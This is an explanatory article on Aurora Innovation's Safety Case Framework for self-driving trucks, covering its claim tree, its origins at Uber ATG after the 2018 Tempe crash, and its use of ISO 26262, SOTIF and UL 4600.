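# Aurora Innovation's Safety Case Framework for self-driving vehicles

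## What is a safety case, and what did Aurora publish in 2021?

Aurora Innovation is an American self-driving company, founded in 2017. Its product, the Aurora Driver, combines hardware, software and data services and goes into vehicles that other companies build, mainly heavy trucks. Chris Urmson, the co-founder and chief executive, used to run Google's self-driving car programme, now called Waymo. In August 2021 Aurora published the upper part of its Safety Case Framework, a tree of claims meant to show that its vehicles are safe enough for public roads. In 2025 it used the framework to approve its first driverless trucks.

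### Claims and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Because the argument is specific to an environment, a safety case for trucks on a dry Texas interstate would not cover the same trucks in a snowy city. Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, take the definition from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. Nat Beuse is Aurora's vice president of safety and has been the framework's main public advocate.

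The argument consists of claims, which are statements that need support, either from narrower claims beneath them or from evidence such as a test result, a peer review or an audit. One of Aurora's claims is "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety", where an indicator might be the rate of hard braking. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) gives a simpler example: if the company claims that it can maintain its vehicles properly, its maintenance requirements and procedures are part of the evidence. A developer divides the broad claim at the top of its safety case into narrower ones until each can be checked against a document or a measurement. Evidence also needs a claim, and Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) calls evidence without one "simply trivia". Ten thousand braking tests, for example, prove little until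 someone states what they are supposed to prove.

Engineers often draw safety arguments as trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim is a goal, hence the G in Aurora's claim numbers. A strategy can be placed between a goal and the smaller goals below it to explain why the goal is divided that way. A context box defines a term or specifies a condition, such as which roads the goal covers, and the lowest branches end in evidence. The tree makes it easier for a reader to check, at any branching, whether all the lower goals could be true while the upper one was false. Aurora uses a hybrid of GSN and ordinary prose, according to its *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021).

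Safety cases came from industries in which a single accident can kill many people. According to *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), British rules on major hazards in the chemical industry required a written report of this kind in 1989. The better-known source is the Cullen report of 1990, from the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, in which explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. The inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Aurora's overview traces the idea from there to British defence standards in the mid-1990s, a European railway standard in 2003, American medical-device submissions in 2010 and international nuclear guidance in 2012.

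The car industry was late to adopt safety cases. ISO 26262, a standard on what happens when a vehicle's electronics fail, introduced the term to the industry in 2011. UL 4600, a standard for assessing the safety case of an autonomous product, followed in 2020. Wagner and Carlan consider safety cases best practice for autonomous vehicles from that point, though no federal rule required Aurora to write one.

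### The trouble with counting miles

Aurora rejected the obvious alternative to a safety case, which is to drive a very long way and count the crashes. Beuse supported this decision with a 2016 calculation from the research organisation RAND. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone before its record showed that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

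American drivers killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Let R be the probability of completing one mile without a death. At the human rate, R is 1 minus 0.0000000109. If the miles are independent of one another, the probability of completing n of them without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The confidence C that a clean record provides is then 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives

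n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

for 95% confidence. Put the other way round, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one in twenty chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

That figure assumes the fleet has no deaths. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for fleets that do have failures, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it lies below a ceiling, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive some 8.8 billion miles and have 96 deaths. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

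The arithmetic is sound, but it is a problem for deaths because they are rare. Injuries and crashes are much more common, and Kalra and Paddock point out that a few million miles without one would be enough. Developers can drive that far. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) introduced data from 6.1 million automated miles in Arizona with a trained person ready to take over, plus 65,000 with nobody at the wheel. Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary collisions long before it provides any about fatal ones, though the results are harder to interpret when a person is ready to intervene.

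Beuse's second objection, in the announcement of the framework, was that any change to the software or hardware restarts the count, since the old miles belong to a different system (Aurora, 2021). The formula does assume one fixed system, and even a hundred trucks at a steady 60 miles an hour would need more than five years to drive their 275 million miles, which is a long time to leave software unchanged. But the objection goes too far if taken literally, because a new version usually shares most of its behaviour with the last one, and engineers can replay old situations in simulation to see what has changed. They then need to explain which old evidence still counts and why, and a safety case is one place to do that.

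Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, called for new methods, and expected uncertainty to persist even with them. None of this proves that a safety case can demonstrate what test-driving cannot. A safety case's tree of claims lets a company combine many kinds of partial evidence and state openly how they are meant to support the conclusion that a vehicle is safe, but it does not measure a fatality rate.

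### The August 2021 release

Aurora published the framework on 17 August 2021, though its pages carry three dates for the release. The announcement, an interview with Beuse, is dated 17 August, the written supplement 18 August and the press release 19 August. Butcher (2021), in the trade report *Aurora makes autonomous Safety Case Framework public*, confirms the first date by quoting Beuse on the version "we are publishing today (Aug 17)". The press release also uses the word "today", but it went out two days later.

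The main item was an interactive diagram on a dedicated website. Its top-level claim is "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Below that are five principles (proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy), each of which opens into narrower claims. Aurora said it was sharing the top four levels, but the tree goes deeper. The supplement quotes a claim about who may have the keys to a test vehicle, whose number, G1.4.1.4.2, puts it at least one level further down.

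Aurora published the framework, a master set of claims that the supplement compares to a generic blueprint. Aurora selects from these claims to make a separate safety case for each combination of vehicle, use and driving conditions. For example, the rule about keys applies only while a vehicle operator, the trained person who can take over from the system, sits in the cab. Aurora did not publish a finished safety case or the evidence, much of which did not exist yet, since Beuse described it as something the company was still developing.

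According to the supplement, the claims are meant to cover the company's people, processes and culture as well as the vehicle, from the product's design to its decommissioning, including test driving.

Beuse gave internal and external reasons for the framework. Inside Aurora, staff would check at each product milestone which claims applied and what evidence those claims still lacked. Before moving the system to a new environment or a new kind of vehicle, they could estimate how much work remained before they could remove the operator. Outside the company, the framework would show regulators, partners and the public how Aurora reasoned, and Beuse hoped that other developers would follow. Urmson went further, telling Reuters in a report carried by Gadgets 360 (2021) that this was "the only way" to a safe product that a company could sell.

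When Aurora released the framework, it planned to go public later that year at a valuation of about $13 billion and to put trucks into commercial service in late 2023. Days earlier, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. Urmson said the investigation had no bearing on the timing of the release.

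Aurora later revised the diagram. Its front page is marked "updated as of 01/2023", although the text above that note still calls the contents "just our first version" (Aurora, 2023).

### The framework's origin at Uber

The framework's design predates its 2021 release, going back to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and to the night in March 2018 when an ATG test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

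On 18 March 2018 an ATG test car, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It was also designed not to brake in an emergency just to soften a collision, and left that to the operator, who was looking down towards a mobile phone. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included ATG's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which the NTSB traced to an "inadequate safety culture".

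Those failings were largely organisational, which may help explain why the later framework covers a whole company. The NTSB does not make that connection, but Quartz presented the framework as part of Uber's attempt to recover from the crash.

ATG stopped testing on public roads the next day and did not resume until December. In November 2018 it published a safety report, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, together with an outside review of its safety culture. The Eno Center for Transportation observed in *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) that Uber called for measurable standards of safe driving but had not fully developed any of its own. Beuse arrived in December from NHTSA, where he had overseen vehicle safety research. Engadget noted in *Uber hires an NHTSA veteran to bolster its self-driving car plans* (2018) that Uber was then trying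 to repair its reputation for safety.

Slides by ATG's director of product safety engineering, Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, list the same five principles that Aurora uses, in the same order, and mention a safety case in preparation. ATG published its Safety Case Framework three weeks later, on 16 July 2019. Its top-level claim, as Quartz quoted it, was that the company's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's top-level claim is identical apart from the company's name. ATG released the framework under a Creative Commons licence and invited others to borrow and modify it, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

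A revised version followed in 2020. That August, ATG listed the framework's public release among the improvements in an updated safety report to NHTSA. Transport Topics covered the report in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

Uber announced the sale of the unit to Aurora on 7 December 2020. Fortune (2020) expected the deal to close in the first quarter of 2021, and it closed in January. Aurora's staff grew from 600 to more than 1,600, according to figures in WPXI's *Aurora closes acquisition of Uber ATG, forms partnership with PACCAR*, so most of the enlarged company came from Uber. Beuse stayed on as head of safety. Aurora already knew the method, since both companies had sat on the panel that approved UL 4600. But its 2021 framework almost certainly came from Uber's, because the two had the same top-level claim and principles, and Beuse led safety at both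 companies.

### Was Aurora first?

Aurora made two carefully worded claims to be first and some looser ones. Beuse said in the announcement that no other company "currently operating in our industry" had shared a safety case framework. Uber ATG had shared its own framework two years earlier, under Beuse, but no longer counted as currently operating because Aurora had bought it. The statement is true but would mislead a reader who did not know this history. Aurora later dropped the qualification and called the framework "industry-first" in *Welcome to Safety Case 101*. On a plain reading, that is wrong, and Quartz had reported Uber's version as the industry's first safety case in 2019.

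Two other documents are relevant, but neither disproves the narrow claim. In October 2020 Waymo published what it called the first framework describing the safety of fully autonomous commercial operations. The document explains how Waymo tests its hardware, driving behaviour and operations and decides that a service is ready, but it is a set of methods, not a claim tree. In Britain, a "Safety Case Framework Report" for vehicle trials had reached its second version by February 2021, when Zenzic (2021) mentioned it in a note on its reviewers. However, Zenzic coordinates British test sites and does not develop vehicles.

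Aurora's other careful claim, that its framework was the first to cover both trucks and passenger cars, is better supported. ATG's version grew out of work on a fleet of Volvo SUVs, and Waymo's announcement concerned a ride-hailing service in Phoenix. But covering both is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because the levels Aurora published are general. A claim such as "The self-driving vehicle is acceptably safe during nominal operation" applies equally to a forty-tonne truck and a saloon car. A truck takes longer to stop and bends in the middle, but such differences appear only further down the tree and in the evidence, which Aurora did not publish.

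## How does the framework argue that a vehicle is acceptably safe?

Every other claim in Aurora's tree supports the top-level claim that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". "Acceptably" means that some risk will remain. In *Welcome to Safety Case 101*, Aurora compares this risk to that of taking a shower, where a non-slip surface makes a fall less likely but still possible. Aurora considers an activity acceptably safe when precautions have reduced its risk enough that it poses no significant danger to the people doing it or to anyone nearby. This definition contains no number, so whether a particular crash rate is low enough depends on the claims lower in the tree and the evidence for them.

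### The five principles

Aurora places five claims directly below the top-level claim, one for each principle, and numbers them G1 to G5. Three of them state that the "self-driving vehicle is acceptably safe" in particular circumstances: "during nominal operation" for G1 (Proficient), "in presence of faults and failures" for G2 (Fail-Safe), and "in case of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events" for G4 (Resilient). Under G3 (Continuously Improving), all "identified potential safety issues posing an unreasonable risk to safety" must be "evaluated, and resolved with appropriate corrective and preventative actions". G5 (Trustworthy) is the claim that the "self-driving enterprise", meaning Aurora itself, "is trustworthy".

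The fullest text for the levels below these is in 电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), a page on a Chinese electronics trade site that reprints the English claims beside a translation. Its wording matches the claims that Aurora quotes in its own papers, but Aurora may have changed other claims when it updated the diagram in 2023.

Nominal operation means driving with every part working as intended. G1 covers the design, engineering and testing of the vehicle for its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that Aurora designs the system to handle. Aurora's *Leading with Safety* (2022) gives the example that the vehicle must reliably detect and react to pedestrians, which Aurora tests in simulation and on the road. Pedestrians are rare on highways, so Aurora also uses closed tracks. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes collecting data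 there on people lying in the road at various angles.

G2 applies once something breaks. If a tyre blows out, Aurora's fault management system should detect the damage, check the rest of the truck and pull over when it can do so safely. Pulling over in this way is a minimal risk manoeuvre. It ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a reasonably safe state such as being parked out of traffic. Where possible, the truck continues to a preselected spot on a frontage road, because stopping on the shoulder of a busy highway risks a collision. The manoeuvre has to work on a truck that is already damaged, so Aurora duplicates the steering, braking, power and computing.

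G3 covers how Aurora finds and fixes problems over time. For example, an employee or contractor who notices a danger can file a report, and Aurora's safety staff then look for the root cause and assign someone to correct it. Read literally, G3 applies only to "identified" issues, so a company that never looked for any would satisfy it. A lower-level claim partly addresses this by requiring every functional area of the company to identify safety risks.

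G4 deals with hacking, tampering, human error and unavoidable collisions. After a crash, the Aurora Driver should detect the impact, notify a remote specialist and, once the truck has stopped, keep it from moving while people work around it. Flashing amber lights beside the cab signal to first responders that they can approach.

G5 covers Aurora's safety culture, its dealings with regulators and the public, and outside review. For example, under Aurora's policy on grounding its test fleet, any employee who sees an unreasonable risk can report it as a possible reason to stop the vehicles. A separate policy forbids punishing anyone for reporting.

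### Why the company is part of the argument

Aurora has given two different reasons for including itself in the framework. The one in the 2021 supplement is that Aurora could not fully realise the top-level claim without the trust of the public and of regulators. That is a good reason to seek trust before launching a service, but trust does not by itself make a vehicle safer.

The second reason, which appears in the diagram as the strategy under G5, is better. If the organisation is suitable, works with outsiders and communicates verifiably, "the claims made in G1-G4 are more likely to be accurate". Aurora's own staff write the requirements, run the tests and judge the results, so a careless or intimidated workforce could complete a safety case that was wrong, and the vehicle claims alone would not reveal the error. G5 affects how far anyone should believe the other four claims, although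 it doesn't directly describe how the truck drives.

G1 also covers parts of the company, with claims about manufacturing, maintenance and the supply chain, because a well-designed truck is still dangerous if its brakes are badly fitted. Beuse and Lieu add that departments such as legal and government relations contribute work that a list of engineering requirements would miss. One claim under G5 requires a safety case framework to be publicly available, and Aurora's publication of the diagram is evidence for that claim.

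### From a principle to its lowest claims

A claim's number records its path down the tree. For example, G1.4.1.4.2, the rule about keys to test vehicles, falls under G1 through three intermediate claims: G1.4, that Aurora operates the vehicle according to its operational concept; G1.4.1, that vehicle operators reduce the risk to an acceptable level during testing; and G1.4.1.4, that only those operators can operate the vehicles. The only other claim directly under G1.4.1.4 is about confirming an operator's identity. Aurora works breadth first, trying to list everything a claim needs at one level before dividing any part further, which makes a missing branch easier to notice.

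The reasoning is clearest in G2, where the strategy is to make failures rare and to deal safely with those that still occur. One claim below it is therefore "The rate of failure of the system is reasonably low", and another is that fault mitigation is effective. The mitigation claim is split into detecting faults and responding to them. A good response must start in time, work reliably, carry little risk of its own and remain safe while the fault is still present.

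These claims combine roughly by multiplication. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 miles, that the truck detects 99% of such faults, and that 99% of its responses to them succeed. The truck then handles 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of these faults, leaving one unhandled about every 5 million miles. Halving the fault rate would double that distance, as would halving the failures in both detection and response. Strength in one branch can therefore make up for weakness in another, but checking whether it does requires the actual figures, and Aurora's published claims are worded as "reasonably low" and "acceptably high".

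The vagueness is partly deliberate. According to Beuse and Lieu, the claims state what the argument must achieve, and the engineering teams decide how. The claim on industry standards, for example, names no standard, so Aurora can replace an outdated one without rewriting the argument. But this flexibility leaves the hard decisions to the evidence, which outsiders cannot see. One claim requires the frequency of potentially harmful events to stay below a target, but nobody outside Aurora can tell how demanding that is without knowing the target.

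Beuse (2025) writes in *Guiding the Industry* that the claims at the bottom of the tree should be "detailed, testable statements". Some of the published claims are too general to test. For example, one says that the design of a perception system is "suitably robust", which nobody can test without a definition, so there must be narrower claims or written criteria beneath it. Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which has to produce the evidence. Beuse and Lieu recommend a single owner for every claim but admit that this is awkward when software, hardware and product staff all contribute to it.

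### Kinds of claim and kinds of evidence

Beuse and Lieu sort the claims by subject. Product claims concern the engineering of the driving system, such as whether it perceives its surroundings well enough for the ODD. Process claims concern how Aurora develops the system, such as "Software engineering follows a defined process." Operational claims, such as the rule about keys, concern the use of the vehicles on public roads.

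The framework divides evidence into product evidence and process evidence. In Aurora's supplement, product evidence means technical specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence shows that people produced those documents systematically, with enough rigour, review and independence. Aurora gives an internal audit report as an example.

The shared names can be confusing, because a product claim needs both product evidence and process evidence. To support a claim about braking, a company might offer stopping distances from a test track as product evidence. Good results from a badly run test prove little, so the company might also offer process evidence, such as an audit confirming that the testers calibrated their instruments and reported every run.

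Beuse and Lieu expect the evidence for product claims to change as the system improves, and they expect the evidence for process claims to last longer. So after a software update, Aurora would need to repeat many tests but could keep much of its evidence about processes such as how it trains its engineers.

### An example: the rate of hard braking

G3.1 is the claim that Aurora measures and analyses safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Hard braking is one example. A single hard stop is little evidence of a problem, because braking hard can be the right way to avoid a crash. Aurora therefore tracks the rate of hard stops and investigates when it departs from the historical level.

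Seven claims lie directly under G3.1. The first four require Aurora to define indicators for its safety-related departments, for the driving system, for the enterprise and its off-board functions, and for its safety culture. The last three require that Aurora measures the indicators appropriately, that it analyses them appropriately, and that they are effective. As an indicator, hard braking fits best under G3.1.2, which covers the driving system, and it must also satisfy the last three claims.

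In the announcement of the framework, Aurora named only general kinds of evidence, such as audits. It has not published the evidence for these particular claims, so the last column of the table is hypothetical.

| Claim | What Aurora names | Hypothetical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1.2: indicators exist for the driving system | Hard braking, and data on speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | A written definition, such as slowing by more than 3 metres per second each second, counted per 1,000 miles |
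| G3.1.5: Aurora measures them appropriately | Data from all its testing and development | Calibration records for the trucks' motion sensors |
| G3.1.6: Aurora analyses them appropriately | Comparison with the historical rate, then an investigation | A monthly chart with an alarm level, and a report on each alarm |
| G3.1.7: the indicators are effective | The aim of resolving problems before they become hazardous | A study of whether past alarms led engineers to real faults |

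The alarm level has to allow for chance variation, which is proportionally larger over fewer miles. Suppose the fleet has averaged two hard stops per 1,000 miles. Over the next 50,000 miles, Aurora would expect 100 hard stops. If the stops are independent, the standard deviation is about √100, or 10. A count of 105 would be unremarkable, but 130 would be three standard deviations above the expected count and worth investigating. Over 5,000 miles, Aurora would expect 10 stops with a standard deviation of about 3, so the same 30% rise could easily be chance.

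The rate of hard braking can also fall because a truck is failing to notice obstacles. Aurora's list of data for its indicators includes reaction times and the distance from other road users, which an analyst would need to distinguish smoother driving from worse perception. G3.1.7 is probably the hardest of the seven claims to support, because serious collisions are too rare to show quickly whether an indicator predicts them. It also matters outside its own branch, since Aurora uses the indicators as evidence for many other claims.

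### Tailoring the claims to a vehicle and its use

Aurora calls the selection of claims for each safety case "tailoring", and the selection changes most when the truck runs without a vehicle operator. If a sensor fails with an operator on board, the operator can take over and stop the truck, so the safety case includes claims about hiring, training and certifying operators, keeping them attentive and restricting access to the keys. Without an operator, those claims no longer apply and the truck has to handle the failed sensor itself. Beuse and Lieu write that Aurora then adds claims about reaching a minimal risk condition.

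A risk can remain after the claim that addressed it no longer applies. For example, G1.4.1.4.2 restricts access to "qualified vehicle operators". A driverless truck has no operators, but someone could still tamper with it at a depot, so the claims on misuse and insider threats under G4 have to cover that risk.

In *The lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, Aurora (2022) gave approximate sizes for three safety cases on public roads:

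- with an operator: about 200 claims
- without an operator: almost 500
- without an operator, in vehicles that customers own and run: about 550

Removing the operator must add more new claims than the net difference of nearly 300, because the claims about operators drop out. Aurora did not list the 50 or so extra claims for customers' vehicles, but they presumably cover work such as inspection and maintenance, which Aurora would no longer control. Aurora uses safety checklists instead of a safety case for manual driving on public roads and for autonomous driving on closed tracks with an operator.

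*Autonomous Vehicles* (Beuse, 2024), a set of slides for a talk at MIT, gives a later count of 460 claims: 239 under Proficient, 45 under Fail-Safe, 57 under Continuously Improving, 79 under Resilient and 40 under Trustworthy. The slides do not specify whether these claims make up the whole framework or one safety case. The framework must contain at least as many claims as the largest safety case that Aurora draws from it, so if 460 were the whole framework, Aurora would have cut it considerably since 2022. More likely, Beuse was counting the claims in the driverless safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston, whose progress the slides also report.

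Proficient accounts for just over half of the 460 claims and Fail-Safe for less than a tenth. These counts mainly reflect how finely Aurora has divided each part of the argument, rather than how important each part is. A single claim about backup brakes, for example, may need more evidence than a dozen about training.

If Aurora wrongly leaves out a claim when tailoring the framework, the omission will not be visible in the finished safety case. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would need a list of the omitted claims with a reason for each.

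### The engineers' objections of 2019

Within days of Uber ATG releasing the original framework, engineers criticised it on a mailing list for system safety specialists. Hunter (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, accepted that Uber had published only the first layers but objected that they lacked "the supporting strategy or context". Readers could see how Uber had divided a claim, but not why it had divided it that way or which roads and weather the claim covered.

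Aurora's 2021 text partly addresses the point about strategy. It contains seven strategies, but none under G4, where Hunter had also found gaps in the cybersecurity claims. The strategy under G2 explains why Aurora divides the claim as it does, but "Risk is reduced through a defined process approach" adds almost nothing to the claims about processes around it. Context came mostly from tailoring, which ties each safety case to an ODD. By 2025 Aurora was describing the ODD for its first driverless route in some detail, including a 25 mph limit on sustained winds.

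Hunter also saw a conflict in Uber's claim that over-the-air updates shorten the life of security weaknesses, because a bad update can be as dangerous as an intrusion. Aurora's 2021 text does not include this claim, but any fleet that receives software remotely faces the same danger. Hunter was replying to Martyn Thomas, who had asked "how safe is safe enough?" and what evidence would show it. Aurora's published claims answer neither question.

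The other main objection came from Grazebrook (2019), an Airbus engineer writing in a personal capacity. In a reply under the same title, Grazebrook asked whether Uber had left out the human supervisor, and in particular whether an ordinary person could do the job. Grazebrook allowed that the point might be moot if Uber was building only fully autonomous vehicles, but it still mattered during testing, as the distracted operator in Tempe had shown the year before.

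Aurora's 2021 text addresses this objection with ten claims under G1.4.1 about the operator, who must be able to take control at any time. Lower-level claims require a monitoring system that alerts an inattentive operator, and tests in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault to see whether the operator can keep control of the vehicle.

People still have a role after the operator leaves. Remote specialists advise driverless trucks on problems such as an unusual road closure, but they cannot drive the trucks, and the Aurora Driver follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Grazebrook's question about human capacity also applies to these specialists. The 2021 text requires off-board systems to perform acceptably but has no specific claim about how quickly a specialist can understand a situation or how many trucks one person can supervise.

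## How does the framework use ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600?

Aurora's published claims require faults to be rare and risks to be acceptable, but they do not specify how engineers should find them. For that, Aurora draws mainly on three voluntary industry standards. ISO 26262 covers failures, such as a jammed steering motor. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns situations that the truck's design cannot handle even though nothing has failed. UL 4600 covers the safety case itself, including whether it is thorough enough.

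All three standards have changed recently or soon will. The current edition of ISO 26262, the second, dates from 2018. A 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, one part of the next edition, began on 14 October 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is the first full edition of ISO 21448, and ISO already lists it for revision. The third edition of UL 4600 came out in March 2023. It added driverless trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The edition in force when Aurora published its framework in 2021 therefore did not expressly cover driverless trucks, Aurora's main product.

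### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers apply these definitions in a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Companies rarely publish the results, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, set out a complete analysis. Their vehicle was a driverless truck that protects road workers by following them along the hard shoulder of a German motorway at up to 12 km/h. Their six steps would also work for a truck on an interstate:

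1. List the vehicle's functions, such as steering.
2. Work out how each function could go wrong. For steering, the wheels might turn without a command.
3. Identify the resulting hazard for the whole vehicle: the truck leaves its lane.
4. Combine the hazard with a driving situation, such as cruising at 65 mph beside a car.
5. Rate the combination.
6. Write a safety goal, for example that no steering fault may push the truck out of its lane. The goal carries the rating with it.

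The rating in step 5 depends on three judgements. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries likely to be fatal. Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the vehicle is in the situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how easily the people involved could prevent the harm. At C2, roughly nine in ten drivers could prevent it, and at C3 fewer could.

The standard combines the three ratings with a lookup table, but adding them gives the same answer as long as none is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management, or QM.

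Suppose a steering fault pushes the truck sideways at half a metre per second. If the truck and the car beside it are both in the middle of their lanes, the gap between them is about 1.5 metres, and they touch after three seconds. The ratings below are illustrative, as Aurora has not published its own.

| | Operator in the cab | Nobody in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3: the collision could kill people in the car | S3: the same |
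| Exposure | E4: trucks travel beside cars on almost every trip | E4: the same |
| Controllability | C2: most trained operators could steer back in time | C3: only the car's driver can react |
| Total | 9, or ASIL C | 10, or ASIL D |

An empty cab does not reduce the severity, because the assessment covers everyone at risk. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) quotes the standard's list, which includes cyclists, pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Moving from ASIL C to ASIL D makes the usual target for random hardware failures ten times stricter, from less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours to less than one in 100 million.

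### Controllability without a driver

Controllability made sense when every vehicle had a driver, but Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, call it "potentially problematic" for vehicles without one. Stolte and colleagues concluded that, with nobody on board, controllability depends on the surrounding traffic. They rated a failure to detect obstacles as only QM because a person on the hard shoulder could step out of the way of their slow truck, but few people could do that with a truck travelling at 65 mph.

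A cautious analyst could therefore assign C3 to every hazard on a driverless highway truck. The rating would then depend only on severity and exposure, and any hazard that could kill someone in a common situation would be rated ASIL D.

Engineers can recover some controllability through design. Stolte and colleagues limited how far their truck could turn its wheels in automated operation, so that a fault would push it into the motorway lane more slowly and give other drivers longer to react. The rating for crossing the line fell from ASIL D to ASIL B. The steering limit itself then had to meet ASIL D, because the lower rating depended on it.

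Restricting where a vehicle operates can also lower a rating. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) analysed driverless delivery vans in a depot. The emergency stop needed only QM when the vans drove below 10 mph and people could not freely enter the area, but it needed ASIL C at 10 to 25 mph with pedestrians free to walk anywhere. Aurora's ODD can have the same effect, though a highway truck can't avoid high speeds.

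The method's main weakness is that it relies on judgement. Stolte's group had data for a few of the exposure ratings, but based the severity and controllability ratings entirely on expert opinion. The experts needed several rounds to agree even for a truck that follows another vehicle at running pace, and Aurora has far more situations to consider. The group also warned that relying only on experts could mean missing some scenarios.

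Aurora confirms in its 2025 safety report that it performs this kind of analysis and derives safety goals and requirements from it. Its process also includes mechanical failures, while ISO 26262 covers only electrical and electronic systems. A burst tyre, one of Aurora's examples of a fault, would fall outside the standard.

### When nothing has failed

ISO 26262 is little help with crashes that can happen without any part breaking, because it implicitly assumes that a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Koopman and Widen recount one such crash, in which a robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The robotaxi had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear.

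ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in the design, either an incomplete specification or sensors and software that are not good enough for the task. These weaknesses can stay hidden until what the standard calls a triggering condition, such as a bus that bends in the middle, exposes them. The standard also covers advice from a remote person when that advice could lead to a hazard, so it applies to Aurora's remote specialists.

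SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle can handle them safely. Aurora gives an example for each of the four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Area 2: icy roads |
| Unknown | Area 4: a helicopter landing on the highway | Area 3: a truck carrying windmill blades, if no developer had thought of one |

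Aurora calls its version of the method the Behavior Safety (BeSafe) Analysis Framework. Its engineers search for Area 3 scenarios through guided brainstorming, simulation, and tests on tracks and roads. They also simulate crash types from an NHTSA catalogue, including some that Aurora's trucks have never encountered. Once the engineers recognise a dangerous scenario, it moves to Area 2. They look for a countermeasure, and if they find one that works, the scenario moves to Area 1.

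A countermeasure can restrict when the truck drives instead of improving how it drives. Aurora's trucks cannot drive safely on ice, so Aurora does not send them out when roads are icy. This works if the ice is present or forecast before departure. But the trip between Dallas and Houston takes hours, and conditions can change on the way. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless vehicle must also respond safely when conditions push it outside its ODD without warning. Aurora's trucks are meant to pull over in severe conditions, but they were not designed to do so on ice.

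The windmill blades can only be a hypothetical example of Area 3, because Aurora's trucks have since encountered such loads and, according to Aurora, can respond appropriately. Any scenario that someone can name is already known, so the helicopter also stopped being unknown when Aurora wrote about it. Aurora has not specifically trained its system to detect aircraft but expects the truck's general ability to track unfamiliar objects to be enough. A simulation could test that prediction, and the result would determine whether the scenario belongs in Area 1 or Area 2.

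Testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe scenarios nobody has anticipated, but it takes many miles to show that the rate is low, as it does with deaths. If a fleet drives a million miles without meeting a new unsafe scenario, the true rate could still be as high as one every 330,000 miles, at 95% confidence. The estimate assumes that someone would recognise a new scenario as unsafe, which is doubtful if the truck happened to get through it without a crash.

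Aurora says BeSafe produces a "comprehensive accounting" of triggering conditions, but no such search can establish that it has found them all. Aurora also acknowledges that Area 3 contributes to the remaining risk. Outsiders would benefit from knowing how often Aurora still discovers new unsafe scenarios and whether that rate is falling, but the 2025 report does not include this information.

### How standards enter the argument

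In slides on the framework, Lieu (2021) wrote that no single test, standard or best practice could cover every aspect of an autonomous vehicle's safety, and that Aurora would "harmonize and adapt" several. Aurora's *Out on the road* (2021) describes the framework as "informed by" industry standards.

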